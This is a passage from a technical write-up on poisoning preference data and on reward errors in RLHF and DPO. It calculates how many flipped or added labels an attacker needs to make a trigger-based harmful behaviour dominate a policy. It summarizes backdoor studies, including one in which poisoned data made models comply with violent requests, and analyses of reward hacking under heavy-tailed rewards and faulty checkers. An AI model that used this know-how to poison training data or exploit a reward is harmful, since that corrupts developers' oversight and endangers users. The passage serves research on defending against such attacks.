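The difference between two outputs' rewards is therefore the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. People choose an output with a one-unit advantage about 73% of the time, and one with a two-unit advantage about 88%. If developers rescale the fitted reward before training the policy, they must rescale $\beta$ by the same factor for the figures below to apply.

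### What flipped labels do to the reward

Suppose people prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one 90% of the time. The harmless answer's advantage is $\log 9 = 2.20$. If someone flips a random 20% of the labels, the harmless answer wins in $0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.2 = 74\%$ of comparisons, and its advantage falls to 1.05. If they flip 60%, it wins in 42% of comparisons, and its advantage falls to $-0.32$.

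The errors in the reward difference are $-1.15$ and $-2.52$. Dividing them by $\beta$ gives the shifts in the policy's log-odds between the two answers, which are $-11.5$ and $-25.2$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows the ideal policy's choices when the reference policy assigns the two answers equal probability.

| Labels flipped at random | Harmless answer preferred | Its reward advantage | Harmful to harmless answers, β = 1 | Harmful to harmless answers, β = 0.1 |
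|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3.5 billion |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 1 to 2.8 | 1 to 35,000 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 1.4 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy gives each answer as often as the labels favour it, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it favours the majority answer more strongly than the labels do. Flipping 20% of the labels at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the harmful answer 100,000 times more likely relative to the harmless one, but the harmful answer remains rare because most labels still favour the harmless one.

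Randomly flipping labels at a rate $f$ below one half never reverses a majority. It multiplies small reward differences by about $1-2f$ and caps the difference fitted to any directly compared pair at $\log\frac{1-f}{f}$, which is 1.39 when $f = 0.2$. Shrinking every reward difference by the same factor has the same effect as raising $\beta$, so random label noise mostly keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

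An attacker who chooses which labels to flip has a larger effect per flip than one who flips at random. If the attacker flips 20% of all comparisons, choosing only labels that favour the harmless answer, that answer's win rate falls from 90% to 70% and its advantage falls to 0.85. The harmless answer loses its majority once the attacker has flipped more than 40% of the comparisons, whereas random flips would have to exceed 50%.

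### The reward that a target policy needs

So far we have gone from labels to a policy. An attacker with a particular policy $\pi^\dagger$ in mind has to work in the other direction. Rearranging the tilting formula gives the reward that makes $\pi^\dagger$ optimal:

$$r^\dagger(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\dagger(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Any target is therefore attainable in principle, provided the reference policy gives some probability to every output that the target uses.

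Suppose the attacker wants a region $S$ with prior mass $q = 10^{-6}$ to have half the probability. With no reward gap, the half-mass threshold at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.38, which means outputs in $S$ must win about 80% of their comparisons with other outputs. At $\beta = 0.02$, the threshold is 0.28, and they must win about 57%. In general, the odds that an output in $S$ is preferred to one outside it must reach $\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{\beta}$.

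The attacker needs the same win rate in the poisoned data whatever the true reward gap is, because that rate determines the whole fitted difference, $\Delta - g$. The gap changes how many labels the attacker must alter to reach that rate. The next table assumes 1,000 honest comparisons between outputs in $S$ and outputs outside it, with $q = 10^{-6}$.

| β | Win rate S needs | Flips if S honestly wins 50% | Added pairs if S honestly wins 50% | Flips if S honestly wins 10% |
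|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 500 | about 500 million | 900 |
| 0.3 | 98.4% | 484 | about 31,000 | 884 |
| 0.1 | 79.9% | 299 | about 1,490 | 699 |
| 0.02 | 56.9% | 69 | about 159 | 469 |

Flipping a label turns a preference against $S$ into one for it, so an attacker needs fewer flipped labels than added pairs to reach the same win rate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the required win rate approaches 50%. When $\beta$ is small, an attacker therefore needs very few labels to promote outputs that people find as good as the alternatives, but still has to overturn an honest majority to promote outputs that people dislike.

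These counts include only *relevant* comparisons, which may be a tiny share of the dataset, particularly if the poison targets only prompts with a trigger. The calculation also assumes that the reward model gives every output in $S$ the same advantage. In practice, the labels cover a few examples, and the reward model may generalize from them to only part of $S$.

When $\beta$ is small, honest data can produce errors this large by chance. If people are truly indifferent between $S$ and its alternatives, $S$ will still win at least 57 of 100 comparisons about one time in ten. With a reward fitted to that sample and $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal policy would put half its probability on $S$, even if $S$ were a one-in-a-million behaviour under the reference model. A reward model reduces this noise by pooling evidence from similar prompts, but a developer still can't tell from the win rate alone whether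 someone tampered with the labels.

### DPO's implicit reward

DPO, which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, uses the same rearrangement. Write the reward of each output as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z$, and put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\log Z$ cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

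$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is DPO's *implicit reward*. Training on this loss amounts to fitting a reward model whose scores are the policy's own log-ratios.

All the label arithmetic also holds for DPO if the policy can represent any distribution, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the data compare every pair of outputs many times. Under these ideal conditions, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is exactly the tilted policy that RLHF would produce from the same labels. Flipping a random 20% of labels on the pair in the first table would shift DPO's log-odds by the same $-11.5$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

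In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang and colleagues argue that this equivalence holds only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred output of every pair the higher probability. When the reference policy strongly favours the other output, they say, DPO instead optimizes the policy's improvement over the reference. But the substitution above equates two differences, and the equation holds whichever output the policy favours. With unlimited comparisons, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when that condition fails.

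Their warning still helps in judging a poisoned run. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer odds of one in a million against a refusal, and poisoned labels favour the harmful answer 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, minimizing the DPO loss raises those odds only to about one in 17,000. The policy then fits the poisoned labels perfectly but still almost always refuses. DPO's loss measures how well the policy's *change* from the reference matches the labels, so it is a poor guide to what the model will write.

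### What finite data leave open

Real datasets compare only a few outputs for each prompt, and with such data DPO and RLHF can produce different policies. In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. If the data compare only A and B, and people prefer A 60% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss is smallest whenever A is 3.62 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 77.6%, 21.4% and 1% meets that condition, as does one that gives them 7.8%, 2.2% and 90%.

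In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates, including C. The policy would give C a probability of 90% only if the reward model scored C about 7.1 units above B. No label covers C here either, so the reward model may make that mistake, but the mistake would appear in an explicit score that a developer can inspect. With DPO, the probability of C depends on how updates to the shared weights happen to affect it.

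Datasets also often have only one label for each pair. The observed win rate is then 100%, which corresponds to an infinite reward difference, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's log-ratio grows. Fisch and co-authors (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and that the policy often gives almost no probability even to the preferred answers. An explicit reward model trained on single labels has the same tendency, but its scores are finite once training stops, and the KL penalty then limits how far they can move the policy. DPO has no second stage in which $\beta$ could impose this limit. In practice, how far one flipped label moves a DPO policy depends on the length of training and the influence of other examples.

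Measurements by Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, suggest that the effect of poison in DPO spreads beyond the examples that contain it. We might have expected less spread, because Lin and co-authors (2024), also cited in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, found that DPO's implicit reward generalizes much worse than an explicit reward model when the data change. Dutta, Xu and colleagues poisoned preference data so that models would comply with violent requests accompanied by an angry message, then tested the models on angry messages from the training data and on new ones. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after DPO when the poison used many different angry messages.

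| Model | Share poisoned | Messages seen in training | New messages | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1% | 43.0% | 42.2% | 14.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

The new messages worked about as well as the old ones, although the DPO loss contains no term for them. When the poisoned examples all used a single fixed word instead, Llama-3.1-8B at 10% poisoning gave harmful answers to 87.4% of requests with that word but only 51.2% of those with new angry messages. The variety of the poisoned examples affected how widely the behaviour spread.

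We can't infer a reward error from these percentages because they are averages over many requests. An average of 70% could mean 7 to 3 odds of compliance on every request, or near-certain compliance on 70% of them. The poison was also in the fine-tuning data, so it probably raised the prior probability of harmful answers too. The main comparison has no unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much of the harm on ordinary prompts the poison caused.

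### How many pairs an attacker must add

The table of flips and added pairs treats a group of comparisons in isolation. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses the whole dataset at once. The attacker knows the environment, the reference policy, the existing data and the learning algorithm, and adds as few preference pairs as possible to bring the trained policy within a small distance of a chosen target. The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the reward is linear in fixed numerical features of each output, that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in such features up to normalization, and that the attacker can construct a pair with any desired difference in features. Few real attackers would have this much knowledge and control, so the results are close to a worst case.

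The simplest result is for an attacker who supplies the entire dataset. Let $\omega$ be the reward's parameters. The learner fits them with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$ that keeps them small. At the minimum, the pull of the data exactly balances the penalty. If $x_i$ is the reward difference that the fitted model assigns to pair $i$ in favour of its label, this balance implies

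$$\lambda\|\omega\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}}.$$

No term in the sum can exceed 0.278, so an attacker who wants a particular $\omega$ needs at least $\lambda\|\omega\|^2/0.278$ pairs, rounded up. A pair contributes almost nothing if the model already fits it very well or if its reward difference is close to zero.

Inverting the tilting formula gives the $\omega$ that the attacker wants. When the reward and the policy use the same features, this $\omega$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the target's parameters and the reference policy's. If $D$ is the length of that difference, attacking RLHF takes about $\lambda\beta^2D^2/0.278$ poisoned pairs. Halving $\beta$ therefore cuts the number of pairs to a quarter, and doubling $D$ quadruples it.

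In DPO, the learner fits the policy's parameters directly, and Nika and colleagues assume a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance between those parameters and the reference policy's. The same calculation gives about $\lambda D^2/0.278$ pairs, with no factor of $\beta$. With $\lambda = 1$, $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker needs 15 pairs against RLHF and about 1,440 against DPO.

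A successful attack must be larger when the dataset already contains honest comparisons. For RLHF with $\bar n$ existing pairs, the paper proves that some successful attack has a size no greater than the sum of two terms, one proportional to $\beta^2(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\epsilon')^2$, where $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error, and the other proportional to $\bar n$. Both terms grow when the existing comparisons cover some directions in the feature space poorly. Raising a region's probability from one in a million to one half requires a KL divergence of 6.2 from the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. If $\epsilon'$ is ignored, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 divides $\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}^2$ by 25, but it doesn't remove the second term.

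Without a KL penalty, the analysis covers only deterministic targets, and the bound depends on the number of possible situations and actions rather than on the distance to the reference policy.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference policy. Their bounds support this, but when the attacker supplies all the data and both methods use the same features, the ratio of the two bounds rises with $D$ only towards a limit of $1/\beta^2$. This factor arises because the same $\lambda$ multiplies a penalty on reward parameters in RLHF and a penalty on policy parameters in DPO. It would disappear if DPO's penalty applied to its implicit reward instead. The lower bound for DPO also subtracts $\bar n$, so it becomes negative, and so uninformative, when the honest dataset is large compared with $\lambda D^2$.

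The experimental results suggest the opposite. When Dutta and colleagues repeated their attack with PPO, it succeeded somewhat less often than with DPO. For Gemma-2B at 1% poisoning, the success rate on new messages was 57.3% with PPO and 61.7% with DPO. The theory assumes that the learner finds the exact optimum, so it leaves out PPO's need to sample harmful answers. That need could easily outweigh any advantage DPO gets from a penalty on its parameters.

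### Flipping labels that already exist

An annotator may be unable to add pairs and able only to mislabel the ones supplied. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this attacker against DPO, again for a policy that is log-linear in fixed features known to the attacker. Their analysis rests on a property of the logistic loss. Let $h$ be the difference in implicit reward between the two outputs of a pair, the labelled winner's minus the loser's. An honest label pulls the policy towards the winner with strength $\sigma(-h)$, which is small if the policy already agrees with the label. The flipped label pulls towards the loser with strength $\sigma(h)$. The two strengths always add up to one, so replacing one pull with the other changes the gradient by

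$$\beta\,(\psi_w - \psi_l),$$

where $\psi_w$ and $\psi_l$ are the feature vectors of the two outputs. The change doesn't depend on the policy's current parameters.

The attacker's problem is now to select which labels to flip. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss, evaluated at the target policy. The target becomes the optimum of the poisoned loss if the shifts from the flipped labels add up to $-g^\dagger$. Such a set of flips may not exist, because the attacker can combine only the vectors in the dataset, and finding the smallest one is computationally hard in general. Yang, Xu and Lai give two approximate search methods and conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can succeed. An attack is harder when each pair's features differ only slightly and the differences point in many directions.

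Each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, since the feature vectors have length at most one. The attacker therefore needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. The paper notes that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may require more flips. In the earlier table, a smaller $\beta$ instead reduced the number of flips, because $g^\dagger$ also changes with $\beta$. The part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the preference data contains a factor of $\beta$, which cancels in the bound and leaves the mismatch between the honest labels and the preferences that the target policy implies. Those implied preferences move closer to 50% as $\beta$ falls. If people are indifferent to begin with, the mismatch therefore shrinks, which matches the table's fall from 299 flips to 69. Only the penalty on parameters has the opposite effect, because its contribution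 to the bound grows as $1/\beta$.

In their test on real preference data, the researchers used features from a small frozen language model. They chose 7 of 50 labels, computed the gradient shift that flipping them would cause, and tested whether each search method could find the labels from the shift alone. Both found all seven. In a comparable run, the retrained policy was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the target. A solution was certain to exist because the target came from a known set of flips, so the experiment shows that the search works but doesn't measure how often an attacker could reach a target chosen for its harmful behaviour.

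For a neural network, the shift from flipping a label has the same form, with the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities in place of fixed features. Those gradients change during training. An attacker can still use the calculation to make the target policy a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, but training might end at a different stationary point.

In two-stage RLHF, flipping a label also shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss by a fixed vector if the reward is linear in its features. Yang, Xu and Lai stress that this gives no similar guarantee for the final policy, because the policy is trained on the poisoned reward in a separate stage. The log-odds shift of $\Delta/\beta$ holds only at the exact optimum of that second stage, and an attacker can't tell from the labels how close training will come to it.

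## Reward errors without an upper limit

The attacks so far have used errors of a definite size, but some rewards have no upper limit, such as a trading agent's profit, a game score that a bug can inflate, or a numerical rating written by another model. If very high scores are common enough under the reference policy, the tilted policy doesn't exist for any choice of $\beta$.

### When the normalizing constant is infinite

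Let $\tilde r$ be the reward used in training, and let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that an output from the reference policy has a reward above $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a reward *heavy-tailed* if

$$e^{st}\,\bar F(t) \to \infty \quad\text{as } t\to\infty, \text{ for every } s>0.$$

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability $\bar F(t)$ of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Power laws, such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

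Outputs with rewards above $t$ contribute at least $e^{t/\beta}\bar F(t)$ to the normalizing constant $Z$. Setting $s = 1/\beta$ in the definition shows that this lower bound grows without limit as $t$ increases, so $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

The objective then has no maximum. If we cap the reward at some level $M$, the optimal policy for the capped reward achieves an objective value of $\beta\log Z_M$, where $Z_M$ is the corresponding normalizing constant. The same policy does at least as well under the uncapped reward. Since $Z_M$ goes to infinity as $M$ rises, policies can achieve arbitrarily high objective values.

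Exponential tails are a borderline case. If $\bar F(t) = e^{-t/b}$, then $Z$ is finite for $\beta > b$ and infinite otherwise. With $b = 0.2$, the formula works at $\beta = 0.3$ but not at $\beta = 0.1$.

### A large gain for almost no penalty

Kwa and colleagues construct policies that exploit a heavy tail cheaply. Choose a number $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above $t$ to $w = c/t$, and leave the relative probabilities unchanged above and below the threshold. Those outputs score more than $t$, so the mean reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost is

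$$\mathrm{KL} = w\log\frac{w}{\bar F(t)} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\bar F(t)}.$$

For large $t$, this is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$. When the tail is heavy, $\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ is less than any fixed positive multiple of $t$ once $t$ is large enough, so the quantity goes to zero.

Suppose $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ for rewards above 1. Then the mean reward under the reference policy is 1.5, and the average reward above any threshold $t$ is $1.5t$. The table uses $c = 10$.

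| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, new policy | Mean reward | KL divergence | Largest change in average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 16.35 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.50 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.50 | 0.00029 | 0.024 |

Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. In the last row, the penalty at $\beta = 1{,}000$ is only 0.29, while the gain is 15. With a larger $c$ and a higher threshold, we can make the gain arbitrarily large and the penalty arbitrarily small.

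The same construction fails for lighter tails. For an exponential tail with $b = 1$, the KL divergence approaches $c$, so the construction improves the regularized objective only if $\beta$ is below 1. For a standard normal reward, the KL divergence is about $ct/2$, which grows with the threshold $t$.

The last column of the table assumes that the true reward $r$ is normal under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 1. The inequality behind the imaginary adversary then limits any change in the average true reward to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy goes to zero as its KL divergence does, so in the limit all of the apparent improvement is error. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. It extends to language models because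 appending a token has a deterministic result and the reward depends only on the finished text.

They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier Alignment Forum post in the same series, objected that ending up where training began is not catastrophic. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", and that a model no better aligned than its base model is a bad result for its developer. The policies would also be hard to detect because they behave like the reference policy almost all the time, as *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the paper, points out. In the last row, a tester would need about 100,000 samples to see one extreme output.

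The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on KL, because once the mean reward is very large, a policy under a cap gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

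### When light-tailed errors do no harm

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward $r$ and the error $\delta$ are light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, and $r$ has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

The tilting formula gives a short explanation. Because $r$ and $\delta$ are independent, the average of $e^{(r+\delta)/\beta}$ is the product of two averages, and the one for the error cancels:

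$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The policy earns as much true reward as it would without the error. If $r$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, it earns $1/\beta$. But the error changes how far the policy moves from the reference model. A normal error with variance 4 raises the KL divergence from $0.5/\beta^2$ to $2.5/\beta^2$.

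The limit makes sense only if $Z$ stays finite however small $\beta$ becomes. Both tails must therefore be thinner than every exponential, which is stronger than not being heavy-tailed.

Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters even more. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward $r$ is standard normal and the error $\delta$ is normal with variance 4 when $r$ lies between $-1$ and 1, but zero otherwise. This error averages zero for every value of $r$ and has a smaller overall variance than an independent error of variance 4. They model optimization as selecting outputs with $r+\delta$ above a rising threshold. The average true reward then tends to 1, not 0 as they say, because selection still favours the upper end of the noisy interval. Their point still holds because true reward stops growing. The tilted policy behaves the same way. At $\beta = 0.1$ its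 average true reward is 0.89, whereas with an independent error of variance 4 it would be 10.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependent errors under the same selection model. If both quantities are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance, true reward keeps rising with the threshold. For the tilted policy, the change in true reward is

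$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Cov}(r,\delta)}{\beta},$$

which can be negative when the error has the larger variance. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of $-1.5$, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the corrupted reward by 4 and lowers the true reward by 1. All the tails here are as thin as a normal distribution's.

Heavy-tailed errors can be worse when they depend on the true reward. In another of their examples, outputs with large errors tend to have low true reward, so selection drives the true reward towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier called harmful over-optimization like this the *strong* form of Goodhart's law, and over-optimization that is merely useless the *weak* form.

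### Measurements on reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. The smaller model, built on Pythia 1.4B, gave roughly normal rewards, but the plots for the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards looked roughly normal. This second test is more relevant because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

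Random samples contain little information about extreme events, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of about $-1{,}340$ under Llama. A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama has a KL divergence of 13.35. The paper reports a reward gain of 0.02571 for this policy, but the printed expression, $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, equals 0.019. The reported figure would be correct if Llama's average reward were $-0.3329$. Either gain is tiny. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy that keeps only the best 1.6 in a million of Llama's outputs has the same KL divergence and gains more than 4.6 standard deviations.

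For this sequence to hold half the optimal policy's probability mass with no reward gap, $\Delta/\beta$ would have to be about 1,340. At $\beta = 0.1$ that requires an error of 134, far above the measured advantage of about 2. At $\beta = 0.001$ the required advantage falls to 1.34, which is below the measured value, but at so small a $\beta$ the reward gap depends on the best competing outputs instead of the average one, and any output with a similar score and a higher probability would beat the sequence.

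These results are evidence against heavy tails in two reward models, both small by current standards. They are much weaker evidence about poisoning, because a sample of 16,000 texts has a 98% chance of missing a region with a prior mass of one in a million. As in the earlier trigger example, a net advantage of 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ is enough for such a region to dominate the optimal policy, even if every plot of the sampled rewards looks normal.

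To see how a heavy-tailed error affects training, the researchers trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding an error that grew very steeply with the number of times "the" appeared. The training code automatically adjusted the KL coefficient to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its outputs were mostly that word, and the reward passed $10^9$. Anyone reading the outputs would have seen the problem, so training didn't find the hard-to-notice policy the theorem describes. As the researchers say, the result also depends on the settings, and clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

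### Finite outputs and clipped rewards

Strictly, the theorem about heavy tails never applies to a language model with a length limit, because the model has finitely many possible outputs and $Z$ is therefore finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward *effectively* heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. In the PPO experiment, outputs had at most 256 tokens, so the reward had an upper limit, but the limit was too high to help.

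To check this with the power law, we can cap the reward at $R$, so that any higher reward becomes $R$, and compute the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$.

| Ceiling R | Outputs at the ceiling, reference | Outputs at the ceiling, optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 56% |
| 20 | 0.0125% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 97% |

Raising the ceiling makes the top outputs rarer under the reference policy but more common under the optimal policy. The earlier bounds for limited errors hold in every row, but they are too loose to be useful at the higher ceilings.

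Developers can limit the reward by clipping it, which replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. If the range has width $W$, no two outputs differ in reward by more than $W$, so training can multiply the odds of any set of outputs by at most $e^{W/\beta}$. Clipping to between $-1$ and $1$, as is common for Atari games, makes $W = 2$ and gives a limit of 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

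Clipping works best when the upper limit is close to the rewards of good outputs. Suppose ordinary answers have a reward of 3, and a faulty scorer gives a reward of 1,000 to a set of outputs with a total probability of one in a million under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no clipping, these outputs get essentially all the policy's probability. An upper limit of 4 reduces their share to about 2%, but a limit of 5 reduces it only to 99.8%.

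A low limit also gives all outputs above it the same reward, so the reward no longer favors the best of them. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward were clipped, the agent would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### Penalties that grow with rare, extreme outputs

Other remedies replace the KL penalty. KL averages the *logarithm* of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so making a very rare output a trillion times more likely adds little to the penalty if the output remains rare. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2]-1$, averages the squared ratio. For the three policies in the power-law table, $\chi^2$ is about $10^4$, $10^6$ and $10^8$, rising as the KL divergence falls.

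Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of such measures, the Rényi divergences, which have an order $\alpha$ above 1. At order 2, the Rényi divergence is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. With a fixed limit on the divergence, the optimal policy is usually

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\big(\tilde r(y)-\tau,\,0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

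where the limit determines the cut-off $\tau$. At order 2, an output's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the cut-off instead of exponentially. They prove that the gain in mean reward is then finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though the class doesn't include power laws.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Like Kwa and colleagues, they say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs and changes only the distances between scores. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when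 the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model would score highly.

The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because all runs used $\beta = 1$, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same pair of policies, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the divergence, whereas the experiments subtracted $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward. With a truly heavy-tailed reward, this penalized objective still has no maximum. A policy that produces only outputs with rewards above $t$ has a Rényi divergence of $\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ at every order. In the power-law example with $t = 100$, the divergence is 13.8 and the mean reward is 150. The Rényi penalty is large for the discreet policies, but a policy that abandons the reference model altogether can still gain more reward than the penalty subtracts.

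Guarantees for KL-regularized training have the same gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds for learning with an imperfect reward model, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume instead that the true reward has a known correlation $\rho$ with the training reward over the reference policy's behaviour. They build on Laidlaw and co-authors (2025), who used this assumption to justify a chi-squared penalty. Liu and colleagues train the policy for the worst true reward that the correlation allows. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the true reward must improve by at least

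$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the gain that the correlation supports. The second is the worst possible contribution from everything the training reward fails to capture. For the first policy in the power-law table, with $\rho = 0.9$, the bound is $-27.5$ standard deviations, so someone using this method would keep the reference policy.

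In five test environments, including a small RLHF task, the method had better worst-case returns than the one by Laidlaw and co-authors and was competitive on true reward. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the method optimizes for them. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, and the evaluation left out trajectories that went beyond that behaviour. Liu and colleagues also say there is no principled way to choose $\rho$, which they picked by grid search, giving 0.4 for the RLHF task.

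Choosing $\rho$ is especially hard when someone has poisoned the reward. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoning adds an error of 2 on a region with a prior mass of one in a million. The correlation is then about 0.999998. With that value, the bound's penalty cancels the whole apparent gain of 1 for a policy that gives the region half its probability. But a developer who estimates the correlation from 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of seeing no output from the region and measuring a correlation of exactly 1. The penalty is then zero, and the bound includes the whole error as real improvement.

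## Faulty pass/fail checks and very small KL coefficients

In RLVR, a checker often gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, note that many systems reduce rewards to these two values to make the checker harder to exploit. The tilting formula supports this choice, because a wrongly passed answer can get the same reward as a correct answer that passes, but not a higher one.

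### A checker that wrongly passes some answers

Suppose the checker passes every correct answer and also a set $S$ of incorrect ones. Under the reference policy, correct answers have total probability $c$ and $S$ has total probability $s$. Every passing output gets the multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ and every failing output gets 1, so the optimum is

$$\tilde\pi(S) = \frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad \tilde\pi(\text{correct}) = \frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = (s+c)\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s - c.$$

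Outputs in $S$ and correct answers receive the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $s/c$ at every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ only removes probability from the failing outputs. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the share of $S$ approaches $s/(s+c)$, and the policy becomes equivalent to sampling from the reference model until an answer passes.

The table uses $s = 0.001$, first for a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time and then for one that it answers correctly once in 10,000 tries.

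| β | S, easier prompt | Correct, easier prompt | S, harder prompt | Correct, harder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 40.4% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
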